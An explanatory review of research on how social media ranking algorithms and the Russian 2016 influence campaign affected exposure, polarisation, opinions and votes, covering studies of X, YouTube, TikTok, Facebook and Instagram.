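Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, tried to identify the part of X's algorithm that might help low-credibility sources. They rebuilt a simplified version from the code that Twitter published in 2023, and argue that the advantage comes from the final weighted sum of predicted reactions:

1. The system adds up its predictions for each tweet, with weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like.
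2. Because it adds them, enough likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies. One like is always worth 1/27 of a reply, even if the system expects almost nobody to reply.
3. Links to low-credibility sources get more of their engagement from quick reactions, so they benefit from this substitution.

Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility". They found support for the last step in 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up a smaller share of replies, retweets and quotes for low-credibility sources (33%) than for mainstream ones (46%).

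In an invented example, the system predicts that a user has a 40% chance of liking one tweet, a 20% chance of retweeting it and a 1% chance of replying. The tweet's score is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.135 = 0.535. A second tweet has a 10% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a retweet and a 3% chance of a reply, so its score is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.405 = 0.485. The first tweet ranks higher, although the second is three times as likely to get a reply.

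Li and Gao propose a "gate" that lowers a tweet's whole score when the system expects few replies or quotes. If the gate multiplied the first score by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, they would become 0.11 and 0.39, reversing their order. In their simulations, the gate cut low-credibility sources' share of exposure by about 3–8%, depending on how strict it was. Changing the weights instead increased low-credibility tweets' exposure relative to mainstream ones in 74% of 2,083 combinations. The weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference.

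The paper's title overstates this finding. In the 2024 data, tweets linking to low-credibility sources received on average only about a third as many views as tweets linking to mainstream ones. The simulation suggests that low-credibility sources get more exposure than they would under a different formula, but it doesn't show that X favours them over reliable news.

Li and Gao's assumption that a reply is a sign of thought is also doubtful. Bouchaud and colleagues found that toxic tweets got more than twice as many replies per view as other tweets, so a gate that rewards replies could let through the quarrels that worried Facebook's critics. The gate also did nothing about individual false claims. In Li and Gao's test, it would have lowered tweets that users' fact-checking notes had marked as misleading slightly less than similar tweets without notes.

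### The YouTube radicalisation dispute

By 2019 journalists and campaigners were describing a "radicalization pipeline" on YouTube, through which viewers moved from mild videos to extreme ones. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large attempt to measure it. The study sorted channels into mainstream media and three other groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web", academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ; the "alt-lite", who deny supporting white supremacy but entertain its ideas; and the "alt-right", who openly support it.

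YouTube does not publish viewing histories, so the team tracked commenters, using 72 million comments on 330,925 videos. About half of those who commented on alt-right channels in 2018 also commented on channels in the two milder groups. Many had begun by commenting only on the milder channels. Moving from these channels to the alt-right was much more common than moving there from mainstream media channels.

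The comments are good evidence that audiences moved to more extreme channels, but not that recommendations caused the move. Hosts in these groups interviewed and debated one another, which gave viewers another way to discover those channels. The researchers examined recommendations separately, collecting more than two million between May and July 2019 without any viewing history. Alt-lite channels were easy to reach from Intellectual Dark Web channels. Alt-right videos could be reached only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations.

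*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) reported that two earlier audits, using accounts with no watch history, had found that about 5% and 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. It argued that these figures were probably too low, because YouTube bases its recommendations on what people watch. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023) therefore trained its accounts on political videos before following the recommendations. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average recommendation moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing. YouTube recommended plenty of videos that matched the politics each account was trained on, but the recommendations became only very slightly more extreme.

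*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) summarises two studies of real viewers that also gave evidence against a simple pipeline from recommendations to extreme videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked the web browsing of a large representative sample and found that people often reached videos through links on other sites. Chen and colleagues studied a national sample using browser extensions and found that few people watched extreme channels. Those who did tended to subscribe to them already and to hold more hostile views of women. Neither study rules out that a recommendation first introduced some of these viewers to a channel.

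Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the recommender's effect from viewers' own choices in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). Four automated accounts first watched the same videos as a real user, in the same order, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One account then continued with the videos the user had chosen. The other three followed fixed rules, such as always taking the top recommendation beside the current video. On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users had. The difference was largest for the most partisan users, which suggests that those users were seeking out partisan videos themselves.

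*Systematic review*, a 2022 review of research on YouTube, found that six of seven studies implicated the platform's recommender in pathways to extremist content. Such pathways can exist even if few people follow them. One of the reviewed studies tracked participants' viewing and found that 9.2% had watched at least one video from an extremist channel. These participants may have watched only one such video, and the figure does not show how they found it.

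The later work makes it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations were turning large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists by 2019 or afterwards. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, because nobody outside YouTube can replay the recommendations of 2016. Even if recommendations rarely lead viewers to extreme channels, they could still lead many people there because YouTube has so many users.

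### TikTok in the 2024 election

TikTok users choose much less of what they see, because the main "For You" feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. This makes the algorithm's effect easier to isolate. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) set up 21 new accounts a week from April to November 2024, on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The team reports in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* that only 323 of 567 attempts were usable, because phones lost their connections or TikTok detected the bots.

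Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. The largest difference was in videos attacking the account's own party, which made up 14.2% of the partisan videos recommended to Democratic accounts and 5.8% of those recommended to Republican accounts. Both groups were rarely shown videos praising the other party.

To test whether popularity explained the Republican advantage, Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on public figures such as likes, comments, plays and followers. None produced as large an advantage. But the models could not include TikTok's private data, such as how long people watched each video, so a recommender that responded only to viewing time might still have produced the advantage without anyone at TikTok favouring a party.

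The training videos were another possible cause. The researchers matched Republican and Democratic channels by popularity, but 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones tended to be independent creators. TikTok's algorithm may therefore have treated the accounts trained on them as different kinds of viewer. The team could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of all recommendations, and each account was at most a week old.

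The skew is unlikely to be a general feature of recommendation algorithms, because in 2023 the same team had found that YouTube's political recommendations in the United States leaned left.

### Segregation on Facebook, by website or by story

In a 2023 study in *Science*, González-Bailón and colleagues measured ideological segregation in political news on Facebook around the 2020 US election. Their scale ran from 0, where liberals and conservatives see the same sources, to 1, where they have no sources in common. Segregation was high, and it was higher among the posts that appeared in people's feeds than among all the posts available to them.

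Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, objected in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that this increase appeared only when the researchers counted by website. When they counted individual stories, segregation was the same before and after ranking.

Counting by website can make segregation appear to increase because sites such as YouTube host material for both sides. Suppose half the links available to conservatives go to conservative news sites and half to conservative videos on YouTube, while liberals have the same mix of liberal links. Neither side sees the other's stories, so segregation by story is 1. Counted by website, however, both sides appear to share YouTube, so the index is only 0.5. If the ranking then removes all the YouTube links, perhaps because Facebook's own videos load faster, the website index rises to 1 even though neither side has lost any contact with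 the other's views.

Messing had an interest in the question because he and his co-authors had blamed individual choices more than Facebook's algorithm in a 2015 study. But González-Bailón and colleagues had themselves warned that counting by website probably understates segregation. When Messing sent the lead authors an early draft, González-Bailón pointed him to a more detailed breakdown by story. In that breakdown, ranking slightly increased segregation for links shared by users and pages, and reduced it for links shared in groups. Messing accepted this and described the average effect as zero once groups are included.

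On this evidence, feed ranking contributed little to segregation on Facebook in 2020. As Messing notes, a related study of the same election found that a chronological feed would have shown people more political content from like-minded sources. However, most of the segregation was already present in the posts available to each person. Facebook's software had helped to shape which posts were available by suggesting friends, pages and groups, and an audit that starts with those posts leaves out that influence. In a 2016 presentation, Facebook itself had attributed most new memberships in extremist groups to such suggestions.

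### From what people see to what they think

The audits measured hostility and partisanship much more often than falsehood.

| Platform and period | Divisive or partisan content | False or low-credibility content |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | Mainstream right gained most; extremes gained less than moderates | Not measured |
| Twitter, early 2023 | Clear increase in anger and toxicity | More reach when toxic, from observational data |
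| X, 2024 | Not measured | Fewer views than mainstream news; modest help from the formula in simulations |
| YouTube, 2019 onwards | Agreeable recommendations, with little drift to extremes | Not measured |
| Facebook, 2020 | Little or no average increase in segregation by story | Ranking's contribution unclear |
| TikTok, 2024 | More attacks on Democrats than on Republicans | Not measured |

Amplification figures, like the reach figures for Russian posts in 2016, do not measure how many people changed their minds. A young Democrat who saw many anti-Democratic videos on TikTok might have doubted the party, become angrier with Republicans or scrolled past. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure attitudes.

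The reactions that Milli and colleagues recorded come closest to an effect on opinion, but these reactions may fade quickly. The researchers point out that experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months found no significant change in affective polarisation.

Audits can also understate an algorithm's effect. If politicians learn that angry posts reach more people and start writing more of them, chronological feeds will contain more angry posts too.

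## Surveys linked to what people saw: the Russian campaign of 2016

To learn whether propaganda changed people's minds, researchers need to know what each person received and what they thought before and afterwards. A panel survey, which questions the same people several times, records their opinions. If participants also share their Twitter usernames, researchers can look up the accounts they follow and collect the tweets that could have appeared in their feeds. They can then check whether opinions changed more among people who received more Russian tweets.

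Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones removes differences that existed from the start. Suppose that in October, people who received Russian tweets rate a border wall at 70 out of 100, while everyone else rates it at 40. If the two groups' ratings in April were 69 and 39, both rose by one point, and the tweets explain none of the gap. The method can still mislead if the groups' views would have changed by different amounts even without the tweets, for instance because people who follow conservative accounts also watched more of Trump's rallies that summer.

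Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues applied this design to the 2016 election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023). The polling company YouGov questioned 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again in late October, then asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts these people followed, and picked out the Russian ones after Twitter published its list of accounts run by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the St Petersburg company behind the campaign.

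### A few people received most of the tweets

About 63% of the respondents had at least one IRA tweet in their feeds during the eight months before the election. The same share of all American Twitter users would be about 32 million people. But 1% of the respondents, or 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. The study's totals imply that those 15 people received around 140 Russian tweets a day on average, while the least exposed 90% received about ten over the whole eight months.

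| Source of tweets | Average per respondent per day, last month of the campaign | Share going to the most exposed 1% |
|---|---|---|
| National news media | 106 | 24% |
| US politicians | 35 | 37% |
| IRA | 4 | 70% |

The average of four a day is misleading, because in the last month the typical respondent received none.

Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian tweets as Democrats or independents. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for demographics and social media use. They found no second cluster among strong Democrats, which might have appeared if the IRA had reached many left-wing voters it hoped to turn against Clinton. Most of the tweets therefore went to people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway.

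Few people had chosen to follow the Russian accounts. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users. The study also counted a retweet by a famous person as an exposure if the respondent followed that person. For example, members of Trump's family and campaign staff shared posts from an IRA account that posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and gained more than 150,000 followers.

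### What the equivalence tests rule out

In both surveys, respondents gave their general ideology and their positions on eight issues, including the border wall and tariffs on China. They also said where they thought Clinton and Trump stood. Eady and colleagues measured polarisation as the distance between the two candidates' perceived positions. This differs from affective polarisation, because a voter can decide that the candidates are further apart without disliking either of them more. It also differs from issue polarisation, because the voter's own position may not have moved.

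That made 18 outcomes, nine for people's own views and nine for the perceived distance between the candidates. The researchers tested each against two measures of exposure. One recorded whether a person had received any Russian tweets, and the other used the logarithm of the number received, which reduces the influence of a few very large totals. Two of the 36 results were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither indicated greater polarisation.

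A result that isn't significant may only mean that a study was too small to detect an effect. The researchers therefore added equivalence tests, which check whether the data contradict the assumption that an effect is at least as large as a chosen limit, here 0.2 SD, rather than the usual assumption that there is no effect. They tested each outcome once for an increase and once for a decrease. An outcome passes both tests if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2 SD.

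For example, an estimate of 0.05 SD would pass with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14 but fail with an interval from −0.15 to 0.25. Both intervals include zero, so neither result would be significant in an ordinary test.

All but one of the 18 outcomes passed. The estimates were typically about 0.05 SD for issue positions and 0.06 SD for perceived polarisation. This is good evidence against a large shift in opinion among the people who received the tweets. But the limit of 0.2 SD is generous, since a change of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Eady and colleagues cite experiments in which targeted advertisements moved people's views on policy by about 0.01 SD. Their tests could not have ruled out an effect ten times that size.

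### Votes and the Wisconsin margin

The main measure of vote change scored respondents +1 if they preferred Clinton in April and voted for Trump in November, −1 if they did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. A broader measure also counted people who switched from their April favourite to a third party or did not vote, since the IRA had encouraged both. A third measure compared how people ranked the two candidates in April and October. None of the three showed a significant link with exposure.

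The researchers then used their model to predict how people would have voted if nobody had received any Russian tweets. Compared with that prediction, the tweets were associated with a tiny decrease in Trump's vote of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The researchers compared this result with Trump's margin in Wisconsin of 0.77 points, or fewer than 23,000 votes according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

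The paper calls Wisconsin Trump's closest win, but the margins listed in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) show that Michigan and Pennsylvania were closer. Wisconsin is still a useful test, because Clinton needed all three states to win and it had the widest margin of the three. The paper also puts the upper limit of the predicted change at under 0.7 points in one place and at 0.78 in another, so even a direct comparison with Wisconsin's margin of 0.77 points is inconclusive.

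A direct comparison is also wrong in two ways, which have opposite effects. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a shift half the size of the margin is enough to overturn it. But the estimate applies to Twitter users, who were only about 21% of American adults. If the tweets affected nobody else, and Twitter users voted at the same rate as other people, the shift among them would have to be nearly five times as large as the shift in the whole electorate.

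| State | Trump's margin, in points | Shift needed among all voters | Shift needed among Twitter users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.71 |
| Wisconsin | 0.77 | 0.39 | 1.83 |

The study's upper limit of 0.78 points would be enough to change the result in Michigan but far too small in the other two states. On these assumptions, the tweets probably did not decide the election if they persuaded only the Twitter users who received them.

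The assumptions matter, though. The sample was national, and if its members were spread in proportion to population, only about 27 of them lived in Wisconsin. Twitter users there may have received more Russian tweets than average or responded to them differently, and some may have persuaded friends who did not use Twitter. The interval accounts only for chance in who took part in the survey, not for the possibility that people who received more tweets were already moving in a different direction for other reasons. Eady and colleagues therefore decline to call their results causal.

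People who already preferred Trump in April could only keep that preference or move away from him, and they probably received a large share of the tweets. That may explain why the estimates leaned slightly towards Clinton. The results were much the same when the researchers accounted for April preferences. They could not measure anything that happened before April 2016, and by then the IRA had been posting to Americans for well over a year.

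### Active partisans in 2017

An earlier study, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019), measured dislike of the other party directly. It used surveys from October and November 2017 of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. The surveys came from an experiment on another question, which paid some participants to follow a bot that shared the other party's messages. The analysis accounted for this.

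Bail and colleagues looked for interactions with IRA accounts. Liking or retweeting an IRA post counted, and so did following an IRA account or following someone who mentioned one. They compared changes in six outcomes:

- ratings of the opposing party from 0 to 100
- unhappiness about having members of that party as relatives, friends or colleagues
- self-described ideology
- answers to ten questions about policy and political values
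- the number of political accounts a person followed
- the share of those accounts that belonged to the person's own side

They found no significant effect on any of them. People whose feeds already leaned heavily towards their own party were the most likely to have interacted with the IRA, followed by people with a strong interest in politics. For those who did, interactions with Russian accounts made up about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

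Bail and colleagues excluded anyone who had interacted with the IRA before the first survey, so their main comparison was between 44 newly exposed people and 1,106 others. A simple comparison of averages between groups of those sizes has a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a small or even moderate rise in hostility.

The researchers therefore also used other YouGov surveys to follow people from February 2016 to April 2018. That gave them 213 people who had interacted with the IRA at least once, 67 of them three times or more. Again they found no significant effect, even for people who had liked or shared Russian posts. But ideology, on a five-point scale, was the only outcome these surveys measured consistently, so this larger test did not cover affective polarisation.

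The study's timing is another limitation, because Twitter had suspended many IRA accounts in early 2017 and the number active on a typical day had fallen from about 300 to 100. The sample also left out independents, who might have been easier to persuade than committed partisans. Bail and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the IRA influenced the 2016 election.

### What the Twitter surveys leave out

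Neither team knew which tweets people had read. Joshua Tucker, one of Eady's co-authors, told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, that someone who follows ten accounts and logs in daily will see everything those accounts post, while someone who follows 10,000 and logs in monthly will see very little. A list of available tweets also doesn't show which ones Twitter's ranking put first. The counts are therefore an upper limit on what people saw. They also make a real effect harder to detect, because the researchers counted some people as exposed who had seen nothing.

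Few people saw many of the campaign's tweets, which is a good reason to doubt that it changed many votes. But this concentration also means that the estimates depend heavily on a small group of mostly Republican users. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the results might have been different if the same tweets had reached other people. We cannot tell from this sample how seeing 140 Russian tweets a day would have affected an undecided voter.

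Twitter was also only part of the campaign. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the *Esquire* writer Jack Holmes, who compared studying Twitter instead of Facebook to "studying a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi River". It also reports that the commentator Glenn Greenwald treated the study as proof that the whole Russia affair was a conspiracy theory. Tucker rejected that reading. His team had started from the fact that Russia interfered, and had measured one channel of that interference. The study did not cover the Democratic emails that Russian intelligence stole and leaked, or news stories that quoted IRA tweets. In *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated*, published by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Eady warned against concluding that other parts of the campaign had no effect on the election or on Americans' faith in it.

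People who never received a Russian tweet may have heard its message from someone else. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, argue that studies comparing exposed and unexposed people could therefore substantially understate a campaign's influence. They studied a later Russian operation that spread 11 false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president and his wife. In the week each story appeared, the share of X posts about the couple that accused them of corruption or implied it rose from about 10% to 17%. The study did not measure whether people believed the accusations.

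Some researchers have tried to measure indirect effects by comparing days or weeks instead of people. Ruck (2019), in *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls*, found that changes in retweets of IRA posts preceded changes in one candidate's poll numbers by about a week. Campaign news could have caused both, affecting retweets sooner than polls. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, made a stronger comparison using Russian public holidays, which have nothing to do with American politics. IRA staff posted about 35% less on those days, and the Democrats' odds in betting markets were better.

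But the two years of betting before the election contained only about 15 such holidays, and some coincided with important American events, such as Michigan's primaries on 8 March 2016, International Women's Day, a holiday in Russia. The odds also reflect what gamblers expected, and it is unclear why one quiet day on Twitter would change their view of an election months away.

### Facebook advertisements and turnout

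Kim and colleagues had about 13,500 volunteers install a tool that recorded the advertisements Facebook showed them in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers looked for advertisements meant to keep people from voting for their usual party. Some called for a boycott of the election or gave false voting instructions, while others promoted third-party candidates or attacked a candidate on the viewer's own side. The researchers used state records to see which volunteers had voted, rather than people's own accounts, which tend to exaggerate turnout.

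They used 35 characteristics, including race, income, party and past voting, to weight the volunteers who had not seen such advertisements so that they matched those who had. Estimated turnout was 65.9% among people who had seen the advertisements and 67.8% among those who had not, a difference of 1.86 percentage points. This is the best evidence so far that online messages of the kind the IRA used were associated with lower turnout in 2016. It is compatible with the Twitter studies, which looked at different messages and mostly at different outcomes.

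The study is weaker evidence about Russia, because the advertisements came from all kinds of groups that had not reported their spending to the authorities, and the IRA was only one of them. Advertisers and Facebook's delivery system may also have picked people who were already less likely to vote for reasons not captured by the 35 characteristics. Kim and colleagues argue only that self-selection cannot explain the result, since users do not choose which advertisements they see. When the researchers divided the comparison group into people who had seen only other political advertisements and people who had seen none, turnout among those who had seen the unreported groups' advertisements did not differ significantly from turnout in either group.

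The paper also reports that turnout was 14.2 points lower among non-white people in mostly non-white counties of battleground states who saw the advertisements. The comparison group was white people in mostly white counties of other states who did not see them. These groups differed in much more than whether they saw the advertisements, and turnout among all non-white Americans was about 12 points below that of white Americans in 2016. A fairer comparison, within the targeted group, gave a larger gap of 17.3 points, but some subgroups were small and their estimates were imprecise.

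Kim and colleagues convert the average difference into about 4.7 million lost votes nationally, equal to about 1.9% of all American adults. This estimate would be right only if every adult had seen one of the advertisements.

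## Experiments that changed people's feeds

Kim and colleagues had to assume that 35 characteristics captured every important difference between people who saw an advertisement and people who did not. Experimenters avoid that problem by choosing at random whose feed to change. They have switched off ranking algorithms, hidden particular kinds of posts and paid people to leave Facebook. Most of these changes had no measurable effect on how people felt about the other political side. But moving hostile posts down the feed slightly reduced dislike of the other side, and switching on X's algorithm moved some opinions to the right.

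### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The largest experiments come from the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, which academics ran with researchers at Meta. Meta paid the costs and operated the software but could not block publication. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no payment for the project, and registered their analysis plans before they had the data.

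*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known of these experiments, in which a random sample of consenting users received a chronological feed from late September to late December 2020. They spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook they saw about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content. They also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their affective polarisation, issue polarisation and political knowledge did not differ significantly from those of people who kept the ranked feed.

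The chronological feed changed several things at once, and some of the effects could have cancelled out. Extra political and untrustworthy content might have made people more hostile, while less incivility and less time on the site might have made them calmer. The experiment is good evidence that the overall effect over three months was small, but much weaker evidence about the effect of each change.

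The team's other experiments changed one feature of the feed at a time. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports an experiment in which Facebook removed all reshared posts from a random group's feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. Their opinions did not detectably change, but within the study's sample they knew less about the news. Andrew Guess, who led both studies, told Princeton SPIA (2023) that ranking and viral sharing "substantially shape people's experience on these platforms", but that there was limited evidence that they affected attitudes.

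Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea that people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. They first found that the typical American user got 50% of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, and 15% from the other side. The rest came from sources without a clear leaning. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

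For three months, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a random half of 23,377 participants. It lowered every post from those sources, including holiday photographs, because even an apolitical post from a friend can remind people which group they belong to.

| Share of posts seen | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
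| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources with no clear leaning | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From repeat sources of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly, including affective polarisation, extreme ideology and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (SD) on any of them, and seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03 SD. None of their 272 estimates for particular groups, such as conservatives or people with little political knowledge, was significant after they adjusted for the number of tests.

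Participants' reactions partly offset the change. They were more likely than people with the ordinary feed to react to each post they saw from their own side, and less likely to react to each post from the other side.

The experiment that comes closest to testing disinformation itself came from the same project, but its results appeared only in July 2026, in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. For several months around the election, the researchers showed people about 70% less from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and again found no measurable effects on a long list of outcomes. The average user had seen little from these sources to begin with, and a small number of people accounted for most of the exposure.

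### Leaving the platform

Taking away the whole platform is a much stronger treatment. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27% of each group $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day. They paid the others $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks without the platform.

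Most participants kept to the agreement. Those who left Facebook spent about a quarter of the freed time on other apps that the researchers could track, mainly other social media. They also reported getting slightly less political information from television and news sites, so it seems unlikely that they replaced Facebook with news outlets.

Political participation fell by 0.17 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.09 among people who left Instagram, mostly because they posted about politics less and signed fewer online petitions. They were about as likely to vote as people who stayed. Issue polarisation did not change, and the results rule out an effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations.

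Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarisation by an estimated 0.031 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.062 to just under zero. This result was not significant after the team's planned adjustment for testing eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, although it would have been without the adjustment. The Instagram estimate was almost the same, at −0.030 SD. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so if the Facebook effect is real, it equals about a year and a half of that growth.

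The effect on votes also fell just short of the threshold. The researchers scored a vote for Trump as +1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, equivalent to 13 in every 1,000 participants switching from Trump to Biden. (The paper describes this as 1.3% of Trump voters, but the average covers all participants, including those who voted for Biden or didn't vote.) A change of that size would lower Trump's share of the two-party vote within the sample by about 1.2 percentage points, enough to matter in a close state.

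There are good reasons to doubt an effect that large. Ratings of Trump barely moved, and the researchers would have expected a change of only about 0.008 based on the usual link between ratings and votes. The participants were also self-selected. Of the 10.6 million users who were shown Meta's invitations, about 53,000 were willing to give up Facebook for $150 and agreed to take part.

The experiment gives mixed evidence on knowledge. People who left Facebook were worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.10 SD. They were slightly better at telling true statements from false ones then circulating online, by 0.04 SD, though this was also not significant after adjustment. For example, they were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. Using Facebook seems to have helped people learn about real news, but perhaps also led them to believe a few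 more false claims.

Two of the same economists, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, had run a smaller deactivation experiment with 2,897 people before the 2018 midterm elections. Unlike the later study, it found that a month without Facebook reduced issue polarisation, by 0.10 SD. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06 SD, which was not significant. The later paper suggests that leaving one platform makes less difference during a presidential campaign, when people encounter politics everywhere. The two surveys also covered different issues, which could explain the difference in results even if Facebook's influence had not changed.

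Researchers repeated the experiment during France's 2022 presidential election. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines the French results with those of earlier experiments and estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. The French results matched the earlier findings on news knowledge. Results on false beliefs are less consistent across the experiments, and *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* describes the evidence as mixed.

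### The 63 emergency changes

In the 2020 feed experiments, the comparison group kept Facebook's usual ranked feed, but Facebook was changing that feed at the time. Around the election, it made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, meant to make untrustworthy news less visible while false claims of voter fraud were spreading. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued that this could mislead readers. Their letter to *Science*, which had published the experiment, was titled *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of links to more than a thousand news outlets. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower than before. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so more than half of it fell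 in this period.

The criticism matters most for the finding that the ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The difference was 40.9%, and a reader might take it to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. A rough calculation shows how much of it the emergency changes could explain:

1. Set the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content at 100. The ranked feed's share was then about 59.
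2. Suppose the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment. Without them it would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78.
3. The ranked feed would still have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

On these figures, the emergency changes exaggerated the ranked feed's advantage but did not create it. The calculation probably overcorrects, because the fall came almost six weeks into the experiment, but Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the fall. The two teams also used different measures, as one counted posts from anyone with at least two reports for misinformation and the other counted links to poorly rated outlets.

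The finding on attitudes still holds as a comparison between a chronological feed and Facebook's ranked feed as it worked in late 2020, but it is weaker evidence about the ranking Facebook used in ordinary months. Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not learn from that general warning that the system changed halfway through the study.

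Two of the other experiments make it less likely that the emergency changes hid a large effect on attitudes. The deactivation experiment also found no large effect on polarisation, and it ended the day after the election, so it hardly overlapped with the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured. The other experiment cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by 70% without measurably changing people's attitudes, so a 24% cut in the comparison group is unlikely to have hidden much.

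The dispute also exposed a weakness in any experiment that depends on a platform, which is that a company that knows researchers are studying it could in principle improve its feed during the study. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm, and the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

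Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, worked without the company's help. In 2023 any user of X could choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other. Unlike the Meta team, they also switched the algorithm on for people who had not been using it.

YouGov recruited active American users in July 2023. About 76% were already using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and questioned them again about seven weeks later. A total of 4,965 people finished the study. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the researchers could confirm this for a smaller group with a browser extension.

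Switching the algorithm on for people who had been on the chronological feed moved an index of their opinions about policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been on the algorithmic feed had no significant effect (0.02 SD, also in a conservative direction). This second group was three times as large, so a small sample does not explain the lack of a significant effect.

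The raw answers make the pattern easier to see.

| Feed before → feed during the experiment | Republican share of policy priorities | Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | No positive view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

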